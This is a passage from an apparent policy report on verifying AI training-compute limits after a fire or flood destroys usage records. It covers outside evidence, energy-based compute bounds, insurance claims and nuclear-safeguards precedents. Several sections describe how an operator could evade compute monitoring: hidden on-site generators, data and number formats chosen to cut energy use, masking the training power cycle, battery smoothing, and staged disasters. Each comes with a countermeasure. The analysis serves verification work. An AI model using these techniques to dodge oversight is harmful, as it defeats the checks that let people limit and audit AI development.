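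Collapse makes the investigation even harder, because falling floors bury the origin and mix equipment from different levels. An unsafe structure can also keep investigators out, as it did in Strasbourg. Firefighters unavoidably change the scene too, since their hoses move debris and they may have to pull apart walls and equipment to find hidden flames. Little was left of the Barracas warehouse, so the press expected investigators to learn more from the camera footage than from the wreckage.

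People's accounts may not make up for missing evidence. According to Washingtonian, when an investigator from the US fire and explosives agency ATF arrived in Comayagua, Honduras, four days after a fire there, the police chief and the fire marshal gave conflicting versions of where it started and how it spread.

For these reasons, investigators often have the best chance of explaining a fire that did limited damage, while a verifier most needs an explanation after a total loss. Of the fires in Strasbourg, Daejeon, Delhi and Buenos Aires, only the one in Daejeon has a public explanation of both where it began and why. It started during work on the batteries, with people in the room. Four well-known fires are too few to estimate how often causes go unexplained, but they show that a verifier should plan for not getting an answer. No investigator or court has publicly found that anyone set any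 of the three data-center fires to destroy data.

### What "undetermined" tells a verifier

Investigators call a fire's cause undetermined when they cannot establish what happened. That finding neither suggests arson nor rules it out. An honest operator whose data hall was destroyed may never be able to prove that the fire was accidental, because it destroyed the evidence along with the records.

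The label can also hide useful findings. Investigators in Strasbourg found which equipment failed first but not why, and the Delhi authorities similarly traced the fire there to battery units. Elsewhere, investigators might be unable to say which floor a fire started on. All three fires could get the same label, although the findings in the first two leave far fewer possible explanations. A verifier should ask which explanations the investigators tested, what evidence supported or contradicted each, and which remain open. It should also ask whether laboratory work is continuing, since new results could change the label.

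The more usage records a fire destroys, the more the verifier needs to know whether it was deliberate. If the example cluster had been uploading its records every hour, the verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations during the gap without knowing what caused the fire. If the cluster had not uploaded for a month, the verifier would badly need to know whether the fire was deliberate, but investigators in Buenos Aires still had not agreed on that after twelve years.

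## What evidence survives outside the operator's control?

A fire that destroys a data hall leaves other organizations' records intact. The fire service has a log of the emergency call, the electricity company has meter readings, and customers may have copies of their own data. A verifier can use these to check the operator's claims that the disaster happened, destroyed the usage records and was an accident. But nobody collected them for that purpose, so each covers only part of what the verifier needs to know.

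### Emergency calls and electricity records

Fire services log when a call comes in, when crews arrive and what they find. These logs are strong evidence that a fire happened, because the operator cannot edit them. But a log begins only when the operator decides to call, and in the Strasbourg fire, OVH called seven minutes after the alarm. Firefighters also cannot tell what was on the drives.

Electricity companies record how much power a site draws and when they switch its supply on or off. According to BEA-RI, the Strasbourg fire service alerted the local grid company at 00:52, the company's crew arrived at 01:27, and the company cut the supply remotely at 01:50. The company reported that its network was normal that night, so a grid disturbance is an unlikely cause of the fire.

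These records become more useful when a verifier compares them. The grid company estimated that the site's batteries should have run out at about 02:10. The fire service's log has an entry at 02:14 that there was still current in the burning building. The internet company Netcraft published a graph of the load on one server at the site, which last updated at almost the same time, 01:13 UTC (02:13 in Strasbourg). A copy of Netcraft's article, *3.6 million websites taken offline after fire at OVH datacenters*, on a FreeBSD users' forum preserves the graph's caption.

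At least one server on the site was still running and connected at 02:13, 98 minutes after the 00:35 alarm, though the caption does not identify the building. If an AI operator with hourly uploads had a similar fire, the verifier could look for the same kind of trace. If the operator's servers were online until 02:13, the 00:35 alarm alone would not explain a missing 01:00 upload.

Small differences in reported times are normal. BEA-RI gives two times, 01:42 and 01:28, in different passages for when the whole first floor was burning. Computer Weekly's *OVHcloud confirms no casualties following fire at Strasbourg datacentre campus* repeated local press reports that the fire broke out at 00:47, which was twelve minutes after the alarm. A verifier that treated every such mismatch as a lie would wrongly accuse many honest people.

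### The lightning strike that never happened

On 7 August 2011, part of an Amazon data center in Dublin lost power. Amazon told customers that lightning had hit one of the electricity company's transformers, causing an explosion and a fire. Three days later, Silicon Republic's *Mystery surrounds outage at Amazon's Dublin data centre* (2011) reported that the weather service had no record of a strike in the area at that time. The electricity company, ESB Networks, said one of its substations had developed a fault and that it had no report of an explosion or fire.

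The lightning explanation that Amazon seemed to have invented had apparently come from ESB's own staff at the substation, who thought the damage was consistent with a strike. In its full statement, published in The Next Web's *Questions raised around Amazon’s ‘lightning’ claims at Dublin data center* (2011), ESB described lightning as its own initial assessment and withdrew it. Data Center Knowledge reported that Microsoft, which also had an outage, had passed on the same explanation. A verifier could have mistaken the accounts from Amazon, Microsoft and the press for three independent confirmations, when all of them repeated ESB's mistaken guess.

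ESB also changed its account of how long the power was off. A spokesperson first said less than a second, but in its later statement ESB said about an hour, with a partial outage until 11 p.m. The Irish Times' *ESB says power cut not due to lightning* put the disruption at up to five hours. The first figure may have been for another Amazon data center nearby, which had a voltage dip of less than a second. Records from the Telecity data center next door, where generators ran for 45 minutes, would have helped to settle the question.

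Developer Fusion's *Lightning takes out Amazon, Microsoft clouds in Dublin* reported that the monitoring service CloudHarmony had found Amazon's center unavailable for 2 hours and 59 minutes, while some customers had problems for two days. All of these figures could be right because they measure different things. Servers need time to restart after power returns, and data can take longer to recover.

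Sources even gave different times of day for the failure. ESB put it at 6:16 p.m., but Data Center Dynamics' *Lightning no longer blamed for Amazon data center outage* placed it in the morning. Amazon's account probably used Pacific time, since 6:16 p.m. in Ireland was 10:16 a.m. in Seattle. A verifier should convert every record to one time zone before looking for contradictions.

ESB's records are good evidence about the cause of the power cut because the transformer was in ESB's substation, where Amazon's staff had no obvious access. But a verifier would need evidence from inside Amazon's building to learn why Amazon's backup generators then failed to take over.

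### Lightning networks, river gauges and satellites

Lightning networks locate a strike by timing its radio pulse at several stations. Weather services and private companies run these networks and usually keep the data for years. The networks miss some strikes and misplace others by hundreds of meters, so the lack of a recorded strike does not rule one out. A recorded strike near the site would make an accident more plausible, but it would not prove that the lightning entered the building.

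River gauges can help show whether a flood happened and what it destroyed. Suppose the floor of the example cluster's log store is 139.0 meters above sea level, and the operator reports that a flood ruined every drive. If the river beside the building peaked at 138.2 meters, it probably never reached the room. If it peaked at 139.6 meters, the room could have held about 60 centimeters of water, but drives a meter above the floor should have stayed dry. Environment agencies often keep such readings for decades. However, a gauge several kilometers away may give the wrong level for the site, and river gauges do not detect flooding from a burst pipe or a blocked drain.

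Satellites that watch for wildfires can also detect heat from a large building fire. NASA publishes detections from the VIIRS instrument, whose pixels are about 375 meters wide. One pixel can cover an entire data-center site, so a detection confirms a large fire but doesn't show which building burned. Clouds can hide a fire, and a short fire may start and end between two satellite passes.

Thermal images taken before the disaster could also help show whether the chips were running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists thermal sensing as a way to find unauthorized data centers, since running chips give off heat. A series of images showing a warm roof and active cooling equipment would be a reason to doubt an operator's claim that its cluster had been switched off all spring. However, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

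### A silent server may be undamaged

Internet companies and researchers regularly test whether IP addresses respond, and some keep public archives going back many years. After the Strasbourg fire, Netcraft's *3.6 million websites taken offline after fire at OVH datacenters* (2021) reported that more than 18 percent of OVH's IP addresses in a survey from two weeks earlier no longer responded. The public estimates in BEA-RI's report evidently come from the same measurement, with "more than" changed to "nearly", so they do not independently confirm Netcraft's result.

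Undamaged servers in SBG4 also went offline, so an outage doesn't show that a server was destroyed. A website can also return without its old server having survived. Netcraft found that Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency was back online the same morning, but with a different hosting company.

A cluster that only trains AI models may have a few public IP addresses and no websites, so outsiders might notice when its connection failed but learn little about individual servers.

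### Customers, suppliers and public filings

A verifier can check customers' copies to see directly whether data still exists. On the day of the Strasbourg fire, Channel Daily News (2021) reported that the chess site Lichess had lost only 24 hours of its puzzle history. Search Engine Journal's *OVH Data Center Fire Darkens Thousands of Sites Worldwide* (2021) reported that the video game Rust had 25 European servers offline and that its team expected to lose a large amount of data. A verifier should therefore ask each customer soon about its copies, because many backup systems overwrite old ones within weeks.

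Suppliers, carriers and customs offices have records of accelerator deliveries, and tax and accounting rules usually require them to keep these records for several years. The records help establish how many accelerators a disaster could have destroyed. If suppliers delivered 10,000 accelerators and investigators find the remains of 8,000, the other 2,000 may have melted beyond recognition, or the operator may have moved them before the fire. A delivery note only shows where a chip went first, so the verifier would also have to check for resales, repairs and transfers.

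Companies also file documents with public authorities, but these filings can be out of date. A 2016 declaration for OVH's Strasbourg site listed backup generators with a thermal rating of 12.5 MW. BEA-RI noted that OVH had since added buildings and generators, and after the fire the inspectorate asked OVH to update the declaration. A verifier that used the 2016 figure would have underestimated how much backup power the site could generate.

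Filings made after a disaster leave a dated record of the operator's account. In September 2021, OVH put the damage at about €105 million in a document for France's financial markets regulator. That figure doesn't identify the servers that burned, but OVH would have to explain the change if it later gave a very different account. Public web pages can also provide a dated record if someone saves them. OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* linked to a page where anyone could follow the restart by room and rack. A saved copy would have been a dated list of racks that survived, so OVH could not plausibly have claimed later that those racks had burned.

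Official investigators can bring all this material together and, unlike insurers, have no money at stake in the outcome. But their evidence often comes from the operator. In Strasbourg, the surveillance video, the building plans and the temperature and humidity readings all came from OVH. Nothing suggests that OVH altered them, but at an AI data center under suspicion, the verifier should find out who handled such files before the investigators received them.

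### How the sources compare

How long anyone keeps these records depends on the country and often on a contract. The periods below are typical, but a verifier should not rely on them.

| Source | Who holds it | Usually kept for | How it could mislead | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-service logs | Fire service | Years | They start with the operator's call and omit what was on the drives | That a fire happened and roughly how far it spread |
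| Meter and switching records | Electricity company | Months to years | First accounts may be wrong, and on-site generators are missing | That the power failed and whether the fault began off site |
| Internet measurements | Monitoring companies, researchers | Months to decades | Undamaged servers also go silent | When the site went offline |
| Satellite heat images | Space agencies, imaging companies | Decades | Cloud, coarse pixels and gaps between passes | That a large fire happened |
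| River gauges | Water and environment agencies | Decades | They miss leaks and local drainage problems | That a flood happened and which equipment it could have reached |
| Lightning networks | Weather services, private companies | Years | They miss or misplace some strikes | Whether lightning is a plausible accidental cause |
| Customers' copies | Customers | Until the customer deletes them | They cover only that customer's work | Whether the disaster destroyed every copy |
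| Delivery records | Suppliers, carriers, customs offices | Several years | The chips may have moved since delivery | How many accelerators could have burned |
| Company filings | Regulators, stock exchanges | Years or permanently | The operator wrote them, and they go out of date | What the operator claimed and when |
| Official investigations | Investigators, courts | Reports permanently, physical evidence for less time | They may rely on the operator's data | At best, the answers to all three questions |

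The sources are most useful for establishing whether the disaster happened. Only customers' copies, and sometimes flood levels or an official inspection, help much in determining whether particular records could have survived. Most of the sources can help show whether the disaster was an accident only by ruling out a cause or making one more plausible.

### How much could the chips have computed?

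Electricity records can also limit how much work the accelerators did before the disaster. The example cluster draws 14 MW at full load, so 30 days take 14 MW × 720 hours, or about 10.1 GWh. In that time it can do about 1.04×10^25 operations. Suppose a fire destroys a month of usage records and the electricity company's meter shows 4.2 GWh for that month. If output rises in step with energy, the cluster reached at most about 42 percent of its full output:

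(4.2 ÷ 10.1) × 1.04×10^25 ≈ 4.3×10^24 operations

This is well short of 10^25 operations, so the estimate would support an operator's denial that it had done a run of that size. But the estimate depends on how the cluster used its power and where the power came from.

Idle power lowers the figure, because servers, fans and cooling equipment use electricity even when the accelerators have no work. If the site draws 4 MW while idle, idle power uses up 2.9 GWh in 30 days, leaving 1.3 GWh for computing. Full load would need 7.2 GWh on top of idle power, so the cluster reached about 18 percent of its full output, or 1.9×10^24 operations. The verifier can subtract idle power for the full 30 days only if the servers stayed on. The operator could instead have run the whole site at full load for 300 hours and then switched it off, which also uses 4.2 GWh but gives 4.3×10^24 operations. The verifier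 could use hourly meter readings to tell these cases apart, which a monthly total doesn't allow.

Running the accelerators slowly can raise the figure, because chips usually do more operations per unit of energy at a lower clock speed and voltage. Spread evenly over the month, 4.2 GWh is 5.8 MW. If efficient settings let the cluster reach 55 percent of full speed at that power, it could do 5.7×10^24 operations. It could not reach 10^25 by running slowly, because that many operations in 30 days would require 96 percent of full speed.

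The energy per operation also depends on the numbers the chip is processing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham kept the type of calculation fixed and changed only the data, and the energy per operation varied by a factor of 1.83. Zeros used the least energy, while typical work used about as much as random numbers, near the top of the range. The lowest figure for a 16-bit calculation was 1.16 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the lowest overall was 0.786, in an 8-bit format.

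If the example cluster's entire energy use fell by a factor of 1.83, 4.2 GWh would be enough for 7.9×10^24 operations. Adding the 8-bit saving would raise the total to about 1.2×10^25, above the threshold. A real run could not save this much, because nobody can train a useful model on zeros and the energy used for cooling and networking would not fall in proportion. Still, an operator that chose its number formats and data carefully could exceed a limit that the verifier had calculated from ordinary work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore warn that total energy limits computation "only weakly" against an adversary.

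On-site generators are a bigger problem, because the grid meter does not measure what they produce. ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* reports that xAI ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its Colossus supercomputer in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection. If the example cluster had 8 MW of generators running all month, they would add 5.8 GWh. With the metered 4.2 GWh, that is almost exactly enough to run the cluster at full load for 30 days.

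| Assumption about the metered 4.2 GWh | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Output rises in step with energy | 4.3×10^24 |
| The site also draws 4 MW of idle power all month | 1.9×10^24 |
| Efficient settings give 55 percent of full speed | 5.7×10^24 |
| Generators supply a further 8 MW all month | 1.0×10^25 |

Generators also leave evidence with their fuel suppliers. Diesel engines burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so generating 5.8 GWh would take more than 1.4 million liters, or nearly 50 deliveries by a tanker carrying 30,000 liters. The supplier would have invoices for these deliveries. If turbines ran on pipeline gas instead, the gas company's meter would record how much they used.

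The verifier and the operator must also count operations the same way. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat part of a calculation during training to save memory, so they may perform 1.5×10^25 operations in a run that the operator declares as 10^25. The repeats also use electricity. If the estimate of 4.3×10^24 included repeats in that proportion, only 2.9×10^24 operations would count toward the declared size of a run.

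Customers' invoices provide a check that does not depend on electricity. Suppose independent customers rented 6,000 of the 10,000 accelerators throughout the month and can prove it with their own invoices and job logs. That accounts for 4.3 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10^25 operations would need 6.9 million, far more than the 2.9 million left, and hidden generators would not change that. The verifier would have to confirm that the customers were real and had used the accelerators themselves. This check is unavailable if the operator keeps all its accelerators for its own work.

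### Could power readings show what was computed?

An energy total cannot show what kind of work a cluster did. As Ansari notes, power monitoring alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling.

More detailed readings can show the power cycle of a large training run. The accelerators draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and each cycle takes about a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect this cycle. A billing meter that stores one total every half hour combines about 1,800 cycles into each total. The verifier would therefore have to install a faster meter before any disaster and keep its readings off site.

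Kimpson and colleagues also tested ways of hiding the rhythm, and found that varying the amount of work in each cycle was the most effective. In their simulations, 13 percent of runs hidden this way still escaped detection after a full day, with the detector set to raise a false alarm in one innocent run in a thousand. But in a small training experiment, hiding the rhythm required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, the example cluster would need about 56 days instead of 29 to match a run of 10^25 operations, and the operator would have to explain a longer gap in its records.

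The same meter could wrongly implicate an honest operator, because it detects a regular cycle in power use, and other jobs, such as bulk processing with a finished model, can have one too. An operator could also smooth out the cycle by placing batteries between the accelerators and the meter. It might have batteries there for ordinary reasons, since grid companies want steadier loads. A second meter between the accelerators and the batteries would solve this.

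Small training runs are especially hard to rule out from electricity records. BLOOM, an openly available language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day in training according to Ansari, about 1 percent of what the example cluster draws at full load. The cluster could repeat GPT-3's training in 22 hours using about 0.31 GWh, so a metered 4.2 GWh would be enough to do it 13 times. An honest operator could cite its electricity bill as evidence that it stayed under a limit of 10^25 operations, but the bill would be of little use to either side if the rule forbids a particular kind of model whatever its size.

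## What does an insurance claim prove?

An insurance claim can cover several aspects of a disaster, while a fire-service log or a meter reading covers one. An insurer facing a large claim sends people to the site, asks how the fire started and requests a list of everything that burned. It also has a financial reason to doubt the operator. But it has little reason to ask what the accelerators computed, and it may pay without learning what caused the fire.

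### How a large claim proceeds

Details vary by country and policy, but most large commercial property claims begin when the operator notifies its insurer, usually through a broker. Policies require prompt notice, and under French law the deadline they set normally can't be shorter than five working days. The notice records when the operator first gave its account of the disaster. That account can be an honest mistake, as when the Dublin outage was first blamed on lightning.

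The insurer asks the operator to preserve the scene and protect undamaged property. These requests can conflict, because protecting property may mean disturbing the scene, for example by pulling down an unsafe wall or pumping out water. If the workers photograph what they do and list what they move, a verifier can later find out who handled the drives.

Next, the insurer sends a loss adjuster, who measures the damage and works out how much of it the policy covers. The operator of a large site often hires its own adjuster to argue for a higher payout. Both adjusters inspect the building as soon as it is safe, so they may see the log store months before a verifier does.

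If the cause is unclear, the insurer also hires a fire investigator, often an engineer. If a UPS is the suspected cause, the insurer usually invites its manufacturer to watch the unit being taken apart and tested, because the manufacturer may end up paying. Experts with opposing interests then see the same tests, which makes it harder for any of them to misreport the results.

The operator draws up an inventory of what it lost. US insurers commonly require a "proof of loss" that the policyholder signs under oath, and French insurers ask for a signed statement of losses. The operator supports its figures with invoices and its asset register. The inventory may give each item's serial number, but after a total loss an insurer may accept just quantities and values.

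After paying for damaged equipment, the insurer can usually take it over and sell whatever still has value. Smoke-damaged accelerators may work again after cleaning, so a verifier would want to know who bought them. An operator has a legitimate reason to shred drives before a buyer gets them, because they may hold customers' data, but shredding also destroys any usage records that survived the fire.

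Insurers often pay large claims in installments and agree on the final sum later. They can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as a supplier or a maintenance contractor. This right, called subrogation, gives an insurer a reason to keep looking for the cause after it has paid. But some contracts waive the right, and many of these disputes end in private settlements.

| Document | What it usually contains | What a verifier could learn | Main weakness |
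|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of loss | Date, place, suspected cause | What the operator first claimed | Early guesses may be wrong |
| Photographs and removal lists | The scene, and items that workers moved | Whether drives survived and who took them | They may begin after the clean-up does |
| Adjuster's report | Damage by room, estimated cost | Whether the fire reached the log store | It may write off a whole room without checking each drive |
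| Cause report | Point of origin, equipment involved, tests | Whether an accident is likely | The investigator may stop once the insurer has enough to settle |
| Sworn inventory | Models, quantities, purchase dates, replacement values, sometimes serial numbers | Which accelerators the operator says it lost | The operator wrote it and gains from a longer list |
| Salvage and disposal records | Buyers, items sold, destruction certificates | Where surviving chips and drives went | Bulk sales may list only weights |
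| Settlement | Amounts and dates | That the insurer agreed to pay | It often leaves the cause open |
| Recovery lawsuit | Allegations against a supplier or contractor | A detailed theory of the cause | The insurer wrote it to win money from somebody else |

### What OVHcloud's insurers paid

OVHcloud's €105 million estimate comes from the registration document for its stock-market listing, which the French regulator approved on 17 September 2021. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Fire could cost OVHcloud 105 million, IPO filing reveals* (2021), a company source said OVHcloud had spent €61 million by then. Insurance had covered €58 million of that.

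Insurers had therefore accepted a large part of the claim about six months after the fire, while forensic experts were still looking for the cause. A fire policy normally covers an accidental fire even if nobody finds the cause, so the insurers did not have to wait.

"Covered" could mean that the insurers had paid the €58 million or only that they had agreed to pay it. Business Insurance's *Fire at data center expected to cost $122 million* (2021) reported that OVHcloud had "recovered" the money, but its figures came from DatacenterDynamics, so it does not independently confirm them.

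The French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle broke the estimate down, and DatacenterDynamics repeated its figures.

| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 2.9 |
| Credits for services that customers paid for but did not receive | 5.2 |
| Vouchers for customers, of which they had used 20.5 by 31 August 2021 | 28.3 |
| Scrapping damaged servers | 15.8 |
| Replacing them | 18.4 |
| Exceptional charges, including 32.3 for experts, legal procedures and possible liability | 39.2 |

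These items add up to almost €110 million, not €105 million. The estimate may have counted only some of the vouchers. If only the used ones are counted, the first three items come to €28.6 million, close to the €28 million effect on revenue reported in OVHcloud's *FY2021 financial performance at the high-end of the guidance* (2021). But the total is then €102 million, which is still not €105 million. A verifier would need the claim file to reconcile the figures.

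Most of the estimate is for things other than burned equipment. Only the two server items relate to it, and they cover largely the same machines, once as scrap and once as replacements. The replacement cost isn't enough to calculate how many servers burned, because the answer depends on the price of each server. At €2,000 each, €18.4 million would buy 9,200 servers, but at €4,000 it would buy only 4,600. The €32.3 million was partly a reserve for lawsuits that might never succeed.

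These figures don't make clear how much the insurers finally paid. OVHcloud's annual results for 2021 list €21 million of investment connected with the fire but have no separate line for insurance money. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud reports 14 percent growth but last year's fire caused a loss* later described the €61 million as compensation paid by OVHcloud, and the €3 million not covered by insurance as refunds to customers. OVHcloud did report €3 million of refunds, but in results for a later period, so the two amounts probably match by coincidence. Claim figures can change meaning within a few months as journalists retell them, so a verifier has good reason to ask for the original documents.

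No other fire in Strasbourg's class has comparable public figures. The published losses from Daejeon and Delhi did not come from insurers.

### What insurers knew before and after the fire

Insurers also produce records before a disaster. OVHcloud's *Document d'enregistrement universel 2025* (2025) reports that engineers from its broker and insurers inspect most of its industrial sites every year, and that an outside firm values the equipment and buildings at the largest ones. For an AI data center, reports like these could show how many accelerators were in a hall, how thick its walls were and where the logs were stored. They would be more convincing than an inventory made after a disaster, because the operator would have had no loss to explain when they were written. An operator planning a disaster could still have misled the engineers, and yearly inspections miss equipment moved between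 visits.

The same document describes how insurers reacted to the Strasbourg fire. OVHcloud found it extremely difficult to renew its French property policy in September 2021, and insurers attached many conditions. They lifted these over the renewals of July 2023 and January 2025, once the company had carried out enough of its fire-safety plan. OVHcloud expected its premium for 2026 to be about 59 percent lower than for 2025.

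This history suggests that the insurers regarded Strasbourg as a safety problem. An insurer that believed a customer had burned down its own building would probably refuse to cover that customer. But renewal is only modest evidence that the fire was an accident, since an insurer can have doubts it cannot prove, and a different insurer may take over the risk.

### What an insurer has reason to find out

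Policies generally exclude fires set by the policyholder, so an insurer can save a great deal of money by proving that the operator set the fire. The insurer can afford good investigators, and it sees the operator's accounts, which might reveal debts or unsold equipment. The operator also risks prosecution if it makes a false claim. The Baltimore business owner who burned his premises was convicted of defrauding his insurer, among other crimes.

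An operator that stages a disaster to destroy usage records must therefore either file a fraudulent insurance claim, which invites a hostile investigation, or give up the payout and explain why. If an accelerator and its share of the server cost $30,000, the example cluster is worth $300 million, and the operator would give up that amount by not claiming.

The insurer's interests differ from the verifier's, though. Policies often cover arson by an outsider, and sometimes by an employee who acted alone. The insurer must pay in those cases, so it gains little by finding out whether the arsonist wanted to destroy records.

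An insurer may also pay when it has doubts. Suppose it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of proving that the operator deliberately burned the $300 million cluster. Fighting the claim would save $3 million on average, so if the fight would cost $4 million, paying is cheaper. A verifier trying to rule out a forbidden training run might care a great deal about that 1 percent chance, so it should not treat the payment as proof of an accident.

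A refusal to pay needs similar caution, because the insurer gains if investigators call a fire arson. The insurer's expert may have ruled out accidental causes too quickly, a mistake that fire investigators have often made. Insurers also refuse claims for reasons unrelated to arson, such as when the operator reported the fire late or failed to maintain the sprinklers.

### Does the claim cover the data?

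OVHcloud's description of its 2026 property policy lists buildings, furniture and equipment, along with various costs and losses that follow from physical damage. It does not mention data. Property policies commonly pay for blank drives and for copying data back from a backup, but not for the value of the data.

If the policy excludes the value of data, an operator has no reason to list its usage records in the claim, so their absence from the inventory is not evidence of whether they burned. A claim for copying costs is more informative, because an operator that bills its insurer for restoring activity logs from a backup contradicts itself if it tells the verifier that no copy existed.

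Some policies also cover lost income, and this part of a claim comes closest to describing what the accelerators did. The adjuster calculates the loss from what the equipment earned before the fire. Suppose customers normally rent each accelerator in the example cluster for $2 an hour, and the operator claims $13 million for each month of lost income. That implies customers were renting 6.5 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours available each month. The remaining 0.7 million would be enough for about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold.

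However, an operator that exaggerates its income to get a larger payout also understates the unexplained chip-hours, so the verifier would have to check the claimed income against the customers' own invoices. Neither this method nor the invoices help with accelerators that an operator keeps for its own work.

### Why an operator might list too much

An operator can inflate a claim even if it didn't set the fire or break any rule on AI. If a fire destroys 2,000 accelerators and the operator lists 2,500, it stands to gain an extra $15 million. Insurers look for this kind of fraud, but the extra 500 also matter to the verifier because they may be running somewhere else.

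At the example cluster's speed per chip, 500 accelerators would take about 19 months to complete a run of 10^25 operations. That is slow, but the operator would have chips that officially no longer existed and could combine them with others. If the inventory includes serial numbers, the verifier can keep the list and check whether any of the "destroyed" accelerators turn up later at a repair shop or in another data center.

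Honest claims can also overstate the loss. Replacement value is the price of new equipment, so a claim for five-year-old accelerators may exceed what the operator paid for them. Adjusters may also write off a whole room because testing every server would cost more than replacing them all. Either claim would be reasonable even if some of the drives were still readable.

### Why a missing claim may mean little

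Many organizations have no outside insurer to claim from. Governments often bear their own losses, since they can rebuild a data center with public money. Under a treaty between states, the operators under most suspicion could be state bodies that never file a claim after a fire.

Large companies also pay for some of their own losses. Some set money aside, while others own an insurance subsidiary, called a captive, that insures the rest of the group. A captive produces policies, reports and payments like any other insurer, but the operator controls it, so its acceptance of a claim is not independent evidence.

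A captive often buys its own insurance against very large losses. Suppose the example cluster's captive pays the first $100 million of any loss and outside reinsurers pay the rest. If a fire destroys all $300 million of equipment, the reinsurers owe $200 million and have good reason to investigate. If it destroys only 2,000 accelerators worth $60 million, the captive pays the full amount and nobody outside the group needs to investigate. A high deductible on an ordinary policy has the same effect.

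The verifier may also look for the claim in the wrong place. OVHcloud has data centers in ten countries, but its 2026 policy lists data centers in only six, and its US subsidiaries buy their own insurance. A bank that lends money for accelerators usually requires insurance and may receive the insurer's payment directly. If another company owns the building, there may be separate claims for the building and the chips.

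The 2026 insurance terms for the largest AI data centers are mostly not public. OVHcloud's new policy covers up to €500 million per claim, which the company regards as its maximum possible loss. At $30,000 per accelerator, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have $3 billion of chips and servers, about five times that limit. The owner would probably have to divide the risk among many insurers, keep much of it, or both. When many insurers share a risk, one usually leads the investigation and the others rely on its work, so their agreement to pay does not amount to many separate confirmations of the claim.

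A missing claim is worth investigating when the operator has an ordinary policy with an outside insurer, the loss is far above the deductible, and the deadline for notifying the insurer has passed. Otherwise, the verifier should first find out who would have paid for the loss.

### Who may read the insurer's file?

Insurers do not publish their claim files. The policy and the adjuster's reports contain commercial secrets, and the operator's inventory shows how its data center is built. In many countries, legal privilege also protects documents requested by lawyers or prepared mainly for a lawsuit. It may protect a report on the cause of the disaster, especially if the insurer's lawyers hired the investigator.

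Courts sometimes order insurers to hand over evidence. The law firm CMS gives examples in *Litigation trends in insurance claims*. A lower court in Belgium ordered an insurer to submit its fire expert's reports, photographs and all other documents, and rejected the argument that they were confidential. In Italy, the parties generally decide which documents to submit, but either can ask the court to order the production of a specific document. Switzerland has no general duty to disclose evidence before trial, but claimants there increasingly use rights under insurance and data-protection law to obtain particular information.

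These routes mainly help people who have a legal dispute of their own. A verifier would usually not be a party to the policy or to any lawsuit, and under a treaty it might be a foreign body with no standing in the national courts. Waiting for a judgment could also take longer than a hidden training run.

A rule on usage records would therefore have to require operators to consent before any disaster, as a condition of operating the accelerators. After a disaster, an operator with something to hide would refuse, and an honest one might refuse too because its lawyers feared lawsuits from customers. The consent would have to allow the insurer, broker, adjuster and fire investigator to give the verifier the notice of loss, photographs, inventory, cause report, disposal records and settlement dates. It should also cover inspections and valuations from before the disaster.

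Both the operator and the insurer would have to agree to share the documents, because some of them, and the privilege that protects them, belong to the insurer. The insurer's agreement would need to be a clause in the policy, and reinsurers would need to accept it too. Insurers may object that showing a report to the verifier could waive privilege, allowing a UPS manufacturer to demand the report and use it to defend itself. National law could solve this by stating that disclosure to the verifier does not waive privilege against anyone else.

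The consent could leave out lawyers' advice, because a verifier needs the photographs and test results more than an opinion on who would win in court. Access could still make the files less useful, because investigators who know that a regulator will read their reports may write more cautiously or tell the insurer their doubts by telephone.

If an operator is a state, insures itself or uses a captive insurer, a consent clause would only give the verifier access to a claim file that was empty or that the operator had written. The rule could instead require such operators to name in advance an independent adjuster and fire investigator approved by the verifier. The operator would pay for their work after a disaster, but they would have to send their findings to the operator and the verifier at the same time.

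## How do arms inspectors and courts treat evidence lost in a disaster?

Nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and judges have all had to decide what follows when a party says it cannot produce evidence because of a disaster it did not cause, and its opponents doubt the claim. None of their rules mention AI usage records.

### The duty to report a loss of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, sets out its standard terms. Inspectors compare each state's declared accounts with what they can measure, and any difference counts as "material unaccounted for."

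The state must also send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more material than an agreed limit. It must do the same if the walls or containers around the material have unexpectedly changed so much that somebody could have removed some. The state would therefore have to report a fire that burned through the door of a uranium store, even if every drum was still there. For usage records, the equivalent would be a fire that left the log store unharmed but unlocked for two days.

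States can pass this duty on to companies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.36 Special reports* requires operators under IAEA safeguards to telephone the commission immediately after a loss of nuclear material above the limit in their license. Sites under a separate agreement on US territories in the Caribbean must do so after a loss of any size.

The IAEA may ask for a special inspection to check a special report, or if it finds the state's explanations inadequate. The two sides must then consult at once, but extra access needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it, but inspectors still cannot force their way in. In February 1993 the agency asked for special inspections of two sites in North Korea, whose account of its plutonium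 did not match the agency's measurements. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the UN Security Council in April.

Several provisions of the model text are relevant to disasters. If unusual circumstances limit access for a long time, the state and the agency must promptly agree on another way for the inspectors to do their work. Operators must record what they did to find the cause and size of an accidental loss. A state can write off lost nuclear material only after the agency decides that it has become "practicably irrecoverable."

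The Board can report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state diverted anything. It needs to find only that the agency "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion. Before reporting the state, it must consider how much assurance the other checks provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. The state cannot take such a finding to arbitration. Most of the practical burden therefore falls on the state, because an unexplained gap is enough for a referral, though not enough to conclude that the state cheated.

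### Fukushima: fuel that inspectors could not reach

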